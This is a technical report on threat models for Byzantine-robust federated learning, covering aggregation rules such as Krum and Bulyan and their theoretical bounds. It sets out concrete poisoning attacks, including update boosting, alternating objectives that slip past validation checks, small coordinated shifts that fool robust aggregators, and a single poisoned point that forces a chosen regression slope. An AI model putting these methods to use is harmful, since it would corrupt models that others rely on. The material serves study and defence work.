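# Threat models for robust distributed learning: fake accounts, poisoning and attacks that aim at a chosen model

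## Distributed learning and the Byzantine fault model

In distributed learning, many participants train one statistical model together, each supplying data or computation. A participant here is any source of training input that the system treats as one contributor, such as a processor in a single data centre, a phone, a hospital or a user account on a web platform. When the participants are phones, hospitals or user accounts, nobody can fully vouch for what they send.

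Any definite claim about the security of such a system requires a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend, and what the defender promises to protect. Researchers usually choose the Byzantine fault model, which assumes that up to f of n participants may send arbitrary messages while the rest follow the protocol. Computer scientists devised it for a rather different problem, decades before anyone trained models on phones.

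### Models, losses and gradients

In this report, a model is a vector of numbers called its parameters. A linear model with parameter vector θ predicts the label of a feature vector x by the weighted sum θᵀx. A neural network also computes predictions from a parameter vector, but it has many more parameters and a more complicated formula. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct label y. In linear regression, it is usually ½(θᵀx − y)². The goal of training is to find the θ with the smallest average loss over the data.

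The search normally proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ gₜ

Here θₜ is the model after t steps, gₜ is the gradient at that model, and the learning rate γ scales the step. For example, if the model has a single parameter θ = 1 and the only data point has x = 2 and y = 6, the prediction is 2 and the gradient is (2 − 6) · 2 = −8. With γ = 0.1, one step raises θ to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6, and the loss falls from 8 to 2.88. Further steps bring θ towards 3, where the prediction is exact.

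When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as it is here, the procedure approaches the minimum. Neural network losses are not convex, so the theory usually guarantees only that the procedure approaches a stationary point, a model at which the gradient is zero and descent stops.

### A round of federated learning

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training, but much of it is private.

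1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these participants computes an update from its own data. In the simplest version the update is the gradient of its average loss. In the version that McMahan and colleagues recommend, the participant runs several steps of gradient descent locally and arrives at a new model of its own.
3. Each participant sends its result to the server. The data stay where they are.
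4. The server averages the results, giving each participant a weight proportional to its number of examples, and the average determines the next model.

Everything that follows concerns the averaging in step 4. McMahan and colleagues noted that clients sending corrupted updates are a practical problem, but left it outside the scope of their work. They also saw a privacy advantage in the fact that averaging does not require knowing who sent which update, so updates could travel over an anonymising network. But a server that cannot tell its participants apart will have trouble counting the dishonest ones. Most security analyses assume, for simplicity, that all n participants take part in every round and count equally.

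### One liar among five

Suppose the model has one parameter and five participants propose the updates 1, 3, 4, 4 and 8. Their average is 4, and so is their median, the middle value. Now suppose one of the two participants who proposed 4 becomes dishonest. The other four updates sum to 16, so to make the average −1000, the dishonest participant sends 5 · (−1000) − 16 = −5016. It can produce any other average in the same way.

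In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in general that if the server combines updates by a weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine participant who knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector it chooses, in any number of dimensions. Changing the weights does not help unless the server knows whose weight to set to zero.

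The median, by contrast, stays between 3 and 4 whatever this one liar sends. With −5016 in the list, the sorted values are −5016, 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the median is 3. If the liar sends an enormous positive number instead, the median is 4. If the participant who proposed 8 also turns dishonest, the two liars can place the median anywhere from 1 to 4, which is still within the range of the honest values. With three liars out of five, the protection is gone because they can set the median to any value.

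### From Byzantine generals to machine learning

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals who surround a city, can communicate only by messenger, and must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The traitors stand for computer components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. The three researchers proved that, with oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement if and only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group. Their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, had studied processors that may lie. Lamport recalls in his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that they wrote the later paper mainly to give the problem its new name.

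The Byzantine model is appealing because it makes no assumption about why a component misbehaves. Crashes, software bugs and deliberate sabotage all count as "arbitrary messages", so a system that withstands arbitrary messages withstands all three.

Blanchard and colleagues applied the model to stochastic gradient descent, the variant of gradient descent in which each gradient comes from a random sample of the data. In their setting, a server sends the current parameters to n workers. Of these, n − f return honest estimates of the gradient, and the other f can return anything. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points to a related scheme, based on medians, that Feng and co-authors had proposed in 2014. In the original problem, the generals have no trusted centre, and a traitor can send each of them a different message. Blanchard and colleagues instead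 assume a reliable server that receives one message from each worker and decides alone. The server does not need to reach agreement with anyone, so the tolerable share of liars rises from below a third to below a half. The remaining difficulty is to estimate an average when some of the inputs are false.

### Four robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a function that limits the effect of a minority of extreme inputs. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors the server receives, and let ‖x‖ be the length of a vector x.

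The coordinate-wise trimmed mean treats each coordinate separately. Sort the n values of one coordinate so that v(1) ≤ v(2) ≤ … ≤ v(n). The output in that coordinate is

(v(f+1) + … + v(n−f)) / (n − 2f)

The server drops the f smallest and f largest values and averages the rest, so any false value that remains must lie within the range of the honest ones. Yin and colleagues analysed this rule and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each coordinate, for distributed learning.

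The geometric median is the vector y that minimises the sum of distances

‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖

Because the rule does not square the distances, an input has the same pull on the result whether it is near or far away. In one dimension, the rule gives the ordinary median.

The clipped mean uses a fixed threshold Δ. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, writes it as

(1/n) · Σᵢ min{1, Δ/‖xᵢ‖} · xᵢ

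The server shortens every vector longer than Δ to length Δ and then takes the plain average, so no participant can move the result by more than Δ/n compared with sending nothing.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, selects one of the received vectors. Each xᵢ gets a score

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f vectors xⱼ closest to xᵢ (itself included)

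and the output is the vector with the lowest score, in other words the one with the tightest crowd around it. The restriction to close neighbours is essential. If the server summed the squared distances to all n vectors, two colluding liars could defeat it: one sends something very remote, which drags the centre of all the vectors away from the honest ones, and the other sends that displaced centre and wins. The original version of Krum counts slightly fewer neighbours and needs 2f + 2 < n. The version given here follows the adaptation in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), which works for every f below n/2. A popular extension, MultiKrum, averages the m vectors with the lowest scores.

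The table applies these rules to the earlier example, where the honest updates are 1, 3, 4 and 8, with mean 4, and f = 1. It compares a crude lie with a modest one.

| Rule | Liar sends −5016 | Liar sends 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1000 | 3.62 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| Geometric median | 3 | 3 |
| Clipped mean, Δ = 10 | 1.2 | 3.62 |
| Krum | 4 | 2.1 |

Krum ignores the absurd value and happens to output the honest mean. But the modest value 2.1 is close to 1, 3 and 4, so it gets the lowest score and becomes the output. An attacker therefore often does better with an inconspicuous false value. Yin and colleagues similarly observe that, under plain averaging, false messages of moderate size are hard to detect, and a small number of them can still cause a significant loss of performance.

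### The κ condition

How should one compare such rules? Blanchard and colleagues required, roughly, that the expected output point in about the same direction as the true gradient, and they assumed that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution. The criterion now in general use comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, and makes no assumption about how the inputs arise. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and for every subset S of n − f of them with mean x̄,

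‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summed over the members of S

The squared distance between the output and the honest mean is at most κ times the spread of the honest inputs. The inequality must hold for every set S of n − f participants because the server does not know which ones are honest. In the example, the honest updates have a spread of (9 + 1 + 0 + 16)/4 = 6.5. The lie of 2.1 puts Krum's output 1.9 away from the honest mean. The squared error is therefore 3.61, or 0.56 times the spread.

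If the honest participants all send the same vector, the spread is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector. The clipped mean with a fixed threshold Δ does not meet this requirement. For example, if Δ = 10, four honest participants send 4 and a liar sends −10, the output is 1.2 even though the honest participants agree. The clipped mean therefore has no finite κ, although it does limit the damage per round.

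No rule can bring κ down to zero, as an example with five numbers shows. Suppose the server receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and f = 1. If the participant who sent 1 is lying, the honest inputs are all 0 and the output has to be 0. But if a participant who sent 0 is lying, the honest inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with mean 1/4 and spread 3/16. The output 0 then has a squared error of 1/16, a third of the spread, so κ is at least 1/3. The same argument for general n and f gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). It also shows why f must stay below n/2. If the server receives two zeros and two ones and f = 2, either pair could be the honest one, and no single output equals both 0 and 1.

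Allouah and colleagues proved values of κ for several rules. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) later tightened the value for Krum and gave the first one for MultiKrum, which practitioners had long preferred. The table shows the values these formulas give for 100 participants.

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 36 |
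| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 36 |
| Krum, 2023 bound | 6(1 + r) | 6.75 | 18 |
| Krum, 2026 bound | (√2 + 1)²(1 + r) | 6.56 | 17.5 |
| MultiKrum with m = n − f | (1 + r)(a + b)² | 2.62 | 17.3 |
| Floor for any rule | r | 0.125 | 2 |

Here r = f/(n − 2f), a = (√(n − 2f) + √(2f))/√(n − f) and b = f/(n − f). Apart from the floor, these figures are upper bounds, so a rule's true worst case may be smaller. Bareilles and colleagues define the optimal coefficient κ⋆ of a rule as the largest ratio of squared error to honest spread that any inputs can produce. For most rules, nobody has yet computed κ⋆ exactly.

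The table does show one real difference, which is that κ shrinks towards zero for the trimmed mean when liars are few, but not for Krum or the two medians. Suppose the honest updates are −1, −1, 1 and 1, with mean 0 and spread 1. If a single liar also sends 1, most of the updates are 1 and both the median and Krum return 1, so κ is at least 1 for five participants. One liar can do the same in a larger group whose honest updates are evenly split.

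Allouah and colleagues also connected κ to the outcome of training. Let G² be a bound on the spread of the honest gradients at every model, L a bound on how quickly the gradients change as the parameters change, and T the number of rounds. With a κ-robust rule and learning rate 1/L, gradient descent delivers a model at which the squared length of the honest participants' average gradient is at most

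4κG² + 4L · (starting loss − lowest possible loss)/T

More rounds shrink the last term but not 4κG², which comes from disagreement among honest participants. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee the right model.

### What the model grants and what it takes for granted

The Byzantine model assumes a powerful attacker. The f dishonest participants may send any vectors, vary them from round to round and coordinate them. They are also assumed to know everything, which for Blanchard and colleagues includes the aggregation rule and the honest participants' updates. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks*, call such participants omniscient. Few real attackers see that much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee proved against an omniscient attacker also holds against a less informed one.

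The model is much more restrictive about numbers. It assumes a fixed list of n participants, each of which is and remains a single contributor, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can open fake accounts unless f already counts them all. Federated learning fits this assumption poorly even without fake accounts, because the server draws a new random sample of participants every round. Suppose a fifth of a very large population is dishonest and the server samples ten participants at a time. By the binomial formula, five or more are dishonest in about one round in thirty, and in such a round no aggregation rule has any guarantee.

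The model also assumes that f < n/2 and, in practice, that an upper bound on f is known. The trimmed mean and Krum need this bound as an input because f appears in their formulas. The geometric median doesn't need it to run, though its guarantee still depends on f.

The least conspicuous assumption behind guarantees of this kind is that the honest participants have an average worth recovering. The guarantees measure success against the average loss, or average gradient, of those participants, which is natural when they all hold samples from the same population, as Blanchard and colleagues assumed. When their data differ, the average is still well defined, but the server can mistake an honest participant with unusual data for an attacker, or an attacker for an honest participant with unusual data.

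### Words for attacks

In a gradient attack, a participant sends the server a false update that need not come from any data. In the regression example, an honest participant who holds the point x = 2, y = 6 reports a gradient of −8 at θ = 1. An attacker can report 500 or any other number.

Data poisoning means supplying misleading training data while otherwise following the protocol. If a poisoner changes the label from 6 to −100 and then computes the gradient correctly, they report 204. Boudou and colleagues let the poisoner choose the false data before training begins, with full knowledge of how the honest data are distributed. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Byzantine model also covers data poisoning, because a participant who may send anything may send the gradient of false data.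 The paper separates participants whose entire local data set an attacker can corrupt from those whose data it can corrupt only in part.

Both terms describe how an attacker acts, and either method can serve different goals. An availability attack aims to make the trained model useless for everyone. In the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, the liar does this by keeping an averaging server from ever converging. A model-targeted attack aims to make training end at or near a model the attacker has chosen, called the target model. Hoang uses the term "arbitrary model manipulation" for cases where the attacker can reach any target, and proves that a single poisoned data point is enough to do this in linear and logistic regression without defences. For any honest data and any target, there is a point that, when added to the data, makes the target a minimiser of the training loss.

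## Where the Byzantine guarantees stop

Under the Byzantine fault model, a dishonest participant may send any message and knows everything that the honest participants do. The model is often criticized as too pessimistic, but it can also be criticized as too optimistic because of its other assumptions. It assumes that the dishonest participants are a minority of known size, that the honest participants more or less agree, and that training has succeeded once it converges or once the output of each round is close to the honest mean.

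The number of dishonest participants to expect depends mostly on how easily an attacker can obtain accounts. On the other two points, the objection is largely correct. A training run can satisfy a Byzantine guarantee and still produce a useless model, or an otherwise accurate model with an error that the attacker chose. When honest participants disagree, no aggregation rule can exceed a certain level of accuracy.

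### What convergence leaves open

Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges, in the sense that the gradient of the loss approaches zero. When the loss is not convex, very different models can meet this condition.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the loss 3θ⁴ − 4θ³ − 12θ² + 32. The gradient is 12θ(θ − 2)(θ + 1), so the loss has minima at θ = 2, where it is 0, and at θ = −1, where it is 27, with a local maximum between them at θ = 0. Honest gradient descent from θ = 0.1 with a small learning rate converges to 2. If a dishonest participant pushes the model below 0 in a single early round and follows the protocol from then on, training still converges, but to −1.

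Three papers from 2018 and 2019 presented attacks that exploit this gap. They tested the rules of their time, and later work has addressed some of what they found but has not closed the gap.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that the possible size of such a push grows with the number of parameters d. If each coordinate of the honest gradients varies around the true value with standard deviation s, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2ds². The honest average is more central, so its squared distance from any one honest gradient is only about ds². A liar can therefore add almost s√d to one coordinate of the honest average and still be closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another. This limit, s√d, is about 283 standard deviations with 80,000 parameters and 1,000 with a million.

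The weakness affects every rule that relies on distances alone, because two vectors that differ slightly in every coordinate can be as far apart as two that differ enormously in one. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the margin grows at least as fast as √d. For Krum, it also grows with the number of Byzantine workers, because identical false vectors are at distance zero from one another, which lowers their scores. These workers may not need to see the honest gradients, because they can use their own unbiased estimate in place of the honest average.

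The κ condition, though it came later, does not exclude this kind of error. It limits the total squared error to κ times the honest spread, which here is ds². With κ = 1 and a million parameters, an output that is exact in every coordinate but one may be off by 1,000 standard deviations in that one. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean do exclude it, because each coordinate of their output stays within the range of the honest values. (Large linear models have a different problem with dimension, the arbitrary manipulation that Hoang studied.)

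The experiments used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The networks had about 80,000 parameters for MNIST and a million for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 27 of 57 participants were dishonest, and they attacked only during the first 50 of 1,000 rounds. This ruined training under Krum and under the medoid, a variant of the geometric median that returns one of the received vectors. In the remaining 950 rounds, the model did not escape the region of useless models that the attack had pushed it into. On CIFAR-10, 18 of 39 participants were dishonest and attacked throughout. After 1,000 rounds, accuracy was down 33% under Krum, and the medoid had produced no useful model.

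Only one rule, Brute, withstood the attack, keeping its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5 liars among 11 participants. It averages the n − f received vectors that lie closest together, where n is the number of participants and f the number of liars. To find them, it has to examine every possible subset of that size. With 57 participants and 27 liars, there are about 1.4 · 10¹⁶ subsets, and a single aggregation would take more than five months at a billion subsets per second.

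The paper's introduction claims that a single Byzantine participant can defeat any rule known at the time, but the experiments only partly support this. In the runs reported in the main text, between 23% and 47% of the participants were Byzantine, and Brute withstood them.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a remedy, Bulyan, and named it after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It wraps a second step around an existing robust rule such as Krum:

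1. The server applies Krum to the received vectors, moves the winner into a selection, and repeats this on the remaining vectors until the selection contains n − 2f of them.
2. In each coordinate separately, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so slightly less than a quarter of the participants can be Byzantine. With n = 39 and f = 9, it selects 21 vectors and averages three values in each coordinate.

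The second step removes the huge error in a single coordinate. In each coordinate, it drops the 2f selected values farthest from the median and averages the rest. At most f of the dropped values are false, so any false value that remains in the average is no farther from the median than at least f honest values. From this, the paper derives that the output differs from an honest gradient by on the order of σ/√d in each coordinate, where σ measures the noise of a whole honest gradient. The division by √d assumes that the noise is spread fairly evenly over the coordinates.

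The table lists the outcomes by share of liars.

| Data and initial learning rate | Rule | Honest + dishonest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | Krum, medoid | 30 + 27 | Useless model, even after the attack stops |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | Krum | 21 + 18 | Accuracy down 33% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | Medoid | 21 + 18 | No useful model |
| MNIST, 1 | Krum, medoid | 30 + 9 | Useless model |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Krum, medoid | 30 + 9 | Training succeeds, but slowly |
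| MNIST, 0.2 and 1 | Bulyan | 30 + 9 | Same accuracy as averaging the honest gradients |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | Bulyan | 30 + 9 | Attack has no effect |

A lower learning rate helped Krum and the medoid because each bad update then moved the model less, but Bulyan did not need one. Bulyan's computing time grows like n²d, as Krum's does, while the average's grows like nd. Bulyan also learns more slowly than the average when nobody attacks and each gradient comes from only a few examples, although the slowdown was small with 24 images per gradient on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

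### Small lies in every coordinate

Bulyan and the coordinate-wise rules keep each coordinate near the honest values. A group of attackers can stay within that limit and still shift every coordinate a little, always in the direction that suits them. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that makes limited changes to many parameters, and reports that it evaded all the defences that existed then. The attack can disrupt training or plant a backdoor, a hidden misbehaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses.

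Small changes can be enough. For example, suppose 10 of 50 participants lie, the server uses the coordinate-wise median, and the 40 honest values in some coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the liars all report low values, the median of the 50 values moves to the point that has 15 of the 40 honest values below it, which is about 0.32s below the honest mean. The liars can get the same result by all sending exactly that point, which is closer to the honest mean than three-quarters of the honest values are.

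Krum does worse here than the median. If the liars make the same shift in all d coordinates, the squared distance between a liar and an honest participant is about 1.1ds², compared with 2ds² between two honest participants. The original version of Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, here 38, and selects the vector with the lowest score. A liar scores about 32ds², because nine of its neighbours are exact copies of it, while an honest participant scores about 67ds². Krum therefore selects a liar, and will do so again in the next round.

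A shift of 0.32s is harmless while the true gradient is large. Near the end of training, the true slope in some coordinate may be only 0.1s. The median is then −0.22s, so the parameter moves the wrong way. Noise of the same size from honest workers would cancel out over many rounds, but this error has the same sign every time.

Choosing a better rule does not fully solve the problem, because no guarantee of the κ type can exclude an error as small as the one in the example. The squared error there is a tenth of the honest spread, while the smallest κ that any rule can have for n = 50 and f = 10 is f/(n − 2f), or a third.

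Reducing the spread itself does help. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, note that training becomes more vulnerable as the true gradient shrinks, so they have each participant compute its gradient from more and more examples as training goes on. Using a hundred times as many examples makes s ten times smaller. In the example above, the shift then falls to about 0.03 of the old s, and the slope of 0.1 keeps its sign. The 2022 work on resilient averaging of momentums also aims to reduce the spread, by having each participant average its own gradients over successive rounds.

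Both repairs address sampling noise. But if one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly pensioners, their gradients will differ however many patients each includes.

### An accurate model with a chosen error

The attackers discussed so far wanted to make the model perform badly. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker who wants the model to perform well in general but be wrong about a single input.

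Their main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, small grey images of clothing and shoes in ten classes, and they repeated the basic attack on census data. In one setup there were ten participants. In the other there were 100, and the server drew ten at random in each round. Exactly one participant was dishonest, and it could not see the others' current updates. All participants held data from the same distribution, which makes an unusual update easier to notice. The attacker wanted the model to classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker.

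Training ran until the model reached 91% accuracy on the test images or the rounds ran out. The same network reaches 91.7% when one machine trains it on all the data. The test set has 10,000 images, so even if the sandal were one of them, misclassifying it would lower the accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice.

The server averaged updates from ten participants, so the attacker multiplied its update by ten to offset the dilution. After three rounds the model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still did well on the validation data, which the server keeps separate for checking. Bhagoji and colleagues then assumed that the server checks each update's effect on validation accuracy and its distance from the other updates. The simple attack failed the accuracy check in every round. A refined version, in which the attacker alternated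 between its own goal and ordinary training, passed both checks in almost every round.

Robust aggregation did not stop the attack either. With one attacker among ten participants, well within what Krum tolerates, Krum chose the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the attack succeeded. Under the coordinate-wise median, the model misclassified the sandal with a confidence of nearly 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, but remained accurate on other inputs. The paper is inconsistent about overall accuracy under Krum, first reporting that the model performed well, then saying that it was effective under the median "unlike with Krum". The second remark may refer to the simple version of the attack, which did ruin the model under Krum. The median result is therefore the clearer example of an accurate model with a planted error.

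The experiment does not contradict the convergence theorems because, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, these networks do not meet the theorems' conditions. Even if they did, the experiment would not contradict them, because the theorems are about the average gradient, which one sandal image hardly affects. Later improvements such as Bulyan, larger batches and rules with a smaller κ keep the output closer to the honest mean, so an attacker can shift it less, whatever the goal. But none of these guarantees covers particular inputs. If a defender wants to rule out errors on chosen inputs, the threat model has to include that as a separate requirement.

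### Two worlds with the same reports

Suppose now that the defender is content with the honest mean. How close to it can a server get when the honest participants disagree?

Suppose 100 participants each report a number, and up to 20 of them may lie. The server receives 80 zeros and 20 ones. Two explanations fit these reports.

- In world A, the 20 participants who report 1 are lying. The honest participants all report 0, so their mean is 0.
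- In world B, 20 of the participants who report 0 are lying. The honest participants are the other 60 zeros and the 20 ones, so their mean is 20/80 = 0.25.

The server receives the same reports in both worlds, so it has to give the same output. Suppose a rule's error never exceeds C times the honest diameter, which is the largest distance between any two honest reports. In world A the diameter is 0, so the output has to be 0. In world B the diameter is 1 and an output of 0 is off by 0.25, so C is at least 0.25.

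For general n and f, let n − f participants report 0 and f report 1. World A again forces the output to 0. In world B the honest participants are n − 2f zeros and f ones, with mean f/(n − f) and diameter 1. Hence

C ≥ f/(n − f)

No rule can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times the honest diameter. This bound follows from the same construction that gave the lower bound on κ earlier, with the diameter as the measure of disagreement.

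El-Mhamdi and colleagues state this floor for systems in which every message arrives on time. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove it using the two worlds above, writing F and N for f and n. They also extend it to liars who can only supply false data. They credit the insight that more disagreement means more vulnerability to El-Mhamdi and colleagues and to He and colleagues (2020).

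A server cannot do better by watching the participants over many rounds. The liars in world B behave exactly as honest participants would if their data favoured 0. They can follow the protocol in every round, so the server cannot identify them from their history. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make this precise by giving each participant the loss (θ − x)², where x is the number it would have reported. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the x's, so any training procedure that beat the floor would also solve the averaging problem better than is possible. Let K be the largest difference between two honest participants' gradients at the same model. With 20 liars among 100 participants, no procedure can guarantee a final model at which the average of the honest gradients is shorter than K/4.

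One could reject the argument's requirement that the output be exactly 0 in world A, which comes from measuring error relative to the diameter. If the server is judged on absolute error instead, it can output 0.125 and be wrong by 0.125 in either world. This halves the error floor, but it also lets 20 liars move the result even when all 80 honest participants agree.

As f approaches n/2, the floor approaches the whole diameter. At n/2 there is no guarantee of any size, because either half of the participants could be the honest one. A larger C does not help, because if all participants within each half agree, the honest diameter is 0 in both cases, and so is C times that diameter. The same holds if f exceeds n/2, since f is only an upper limit on the number of liars.

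The floor is higher when messages can take arbitrarily long. The server cannot wait for all 100 messages, because the 20 liars may never send anything. It has to decide after 80, and the missing 20 may be from honest participants. Suppose 40 honest participants hold 0 and 40 hold 1, the liars all report 0, and the attacker delays the messages of 20 participants who hold 1. The server receives 60 zeros and 20 ones. It has to output 0, because the 20 ones could have come from the liars while every honest participant holds 0. But the honest mean is 0.5. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the floor doubles to 2f/(n − f) in this setting, and that no guarantee is possible once a third of the participants may lie.

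| Liars among 100 | Floor, messages on time | Floor, arbitrary delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 33 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.67 | No guarantee |
| 49 | 0.96 | No guarantee |

All figures are multiples of the honest diameter. A server can get reasonably near them when there are few liars. With delays and a very small share of liars, the Brute rule, which averages the most tightly clustered vectors, has an error constant of at most about one and a half times the floor. Its computing time still grows exponentially with the number of participants.

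### How much do honest participants disagree?

The floor is a multiple of the disagreement, so how much it matters depends on the application. If all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, their gradients differ only by sampling noise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that training can then bring the average gradient as close to zero as desired, as long as the liars are few enough. Identical processors in a data centre, the case Blanchard and colleagues had in mind, roughly fit this assumption of a shared distribution. Phones, hospitals and the users of a platform fit it less well.

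*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested existing defences by dividing standard benchmark data among the participants in several uneven ways and recalibrating known attacks to suit them. Heterogeneity gave the attackers more leeway to poison the model, which agrees with the theory. If the data are identically distributed, malicious updates have to stay within the sampling noise to avoid detection, but if the data differ, they can vary as widely as the honest updates do. A defence tested only on identically distributed data has therefore faced an easier test. The paper concludes that research has put much more effort into aggregation rules than into the threat model, and that this may create a false sense of security.

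### Outliers who are telling the truth

In world B, the 20 honest participants who report 1 are a quarter of all honest participants. Any rule that protects the server in world A gives their reports no weight. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that every Byzantine learning algorithm, including their own, has this limitation, because filtering out outliers may in practice discard minorities with very different views. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this unethical in applications such as hate speech moderation, where genuine users will inevitably disagree about which words are abusive. Such cases have no correct answer to check a report against. Some participants who report unusual opinions will be honest, and an attacker can always claim to be one of them.

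The loss occurs even when every participant is honest. Suppose 80 of 100 participants report 0 and 20 report 1, so the mean is 0.2. A trimmed mean with f = 20 drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values, which removes every 1, and returns 0. If 30 participants report 1, the mean is 0.3 but the trimmed mean is about 0.17. The median is 0 even if 49 participants report 1.

Lowering f gives the minority more influence. With f = 10, the trimmed mean of 80 zeros and 20 ones is 0.125, whether the ones come from honest participants or from accounts that an attacker controls.

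## State the attacker's goal: attacks that aim at a chosen model

The bounds discussed so far limit how far an attacker can move the outcome of training, but they don't specify the attacker's goal. A threat model can describe that goal as a harm, such as lower accuracy, or as the exact model the attacker wants the system to learn.

Naming a target model has a practical advantage, because one can then often calculate how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The attacks in this section prepare that data in advance and add it to an ordinary training set. In federated training, an attacker can also steer the shared model round by round, for example with fake clients that all pull it towards the same base model.

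### Harms and target models

Most research on data poisoning starts from the harm an attacker wants to cause, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by that harm. Some attackers want to lower accuracy for everyone. A spammer can fill spam with words that are common in legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it gets worse. Others want one wrong answer, like the attacker who got a sandal classified as a sneaker. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) describes a business or political group that might add fake likes and comments to a social network's training data so that certain users see more of its content. Such a group has no interest in disrupting the rest of the system. A third kind of attacker wants the model to make errors for one group of people but stay accurate for everyone else.

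Each of these harms can be caused by any model in some set. If the harm is "the prediction at x = 1 is at least 4" and the model is a line θx, then every slope θ ≥ 4 causes it. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) call an attack objective-driven if it searches directly for the data that do the most harm. A model-targeted attack first picks one model from the set and then looks for data that produce it.

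The second approach covers the first because the harm depends only on the final trained model, so a method that can reach any target can serve any of these goals, given a suitable target. Aiming at a target model can even reduce the amount of poisoned data needed. Suya and colleagues took classifiers of handwritten ones and sevens that a simple attack had damaged by adding mislabeled training images, and used them as targets for their own attack. For a test error of 5%, the simple attack needed 6,510 poisoned images and theirs needed 1,737. For 15%, the simple attack needed 10,825 and theirs needed 6,192.

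They also compared their model-targeted attack with objective-driven ones on a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by a weighted sum of the features. They first removed the parts of the objective-driven attacks that evade defences, because those parts would have weakened the attacks. The amount of poisoned data was 30% of the amount of clean data. The best objective-driven attack lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92.9%, and the model-targeted attack lowered it to 84.3%.

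The difference between the two descriptions matters to the defender. An attacker needs to reach only one harmful model, but a defender who wants to rule out the harm has to show that the attacker can't reach any of them. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) acknowledge in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that checking a large set of models this way may be computationally infeasible.

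### A regression with one slope

Suppose 100 honest data points all have x = 1 and y = 2, and the model is a line through the origin with slope θ. Honest training gives θ = 2. The attacker wants θ = 5.

With the loss ½(θx − y)², the gradient of one data point is (θx − y)x. At θ = 5, each honest point has a gradient of 3, and these gradients sum to 300. Because the loss is convex, training ends at 5 if all the gradients there sum to zero. The attacker therefore needs poisoned data whose gradients at 5 sum to −300.

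A single point, x = −300 and y = −1501, is enough. The target model predicts −1500, which is 1 too high, so the point's gradient is 1 · (−300) = −300.

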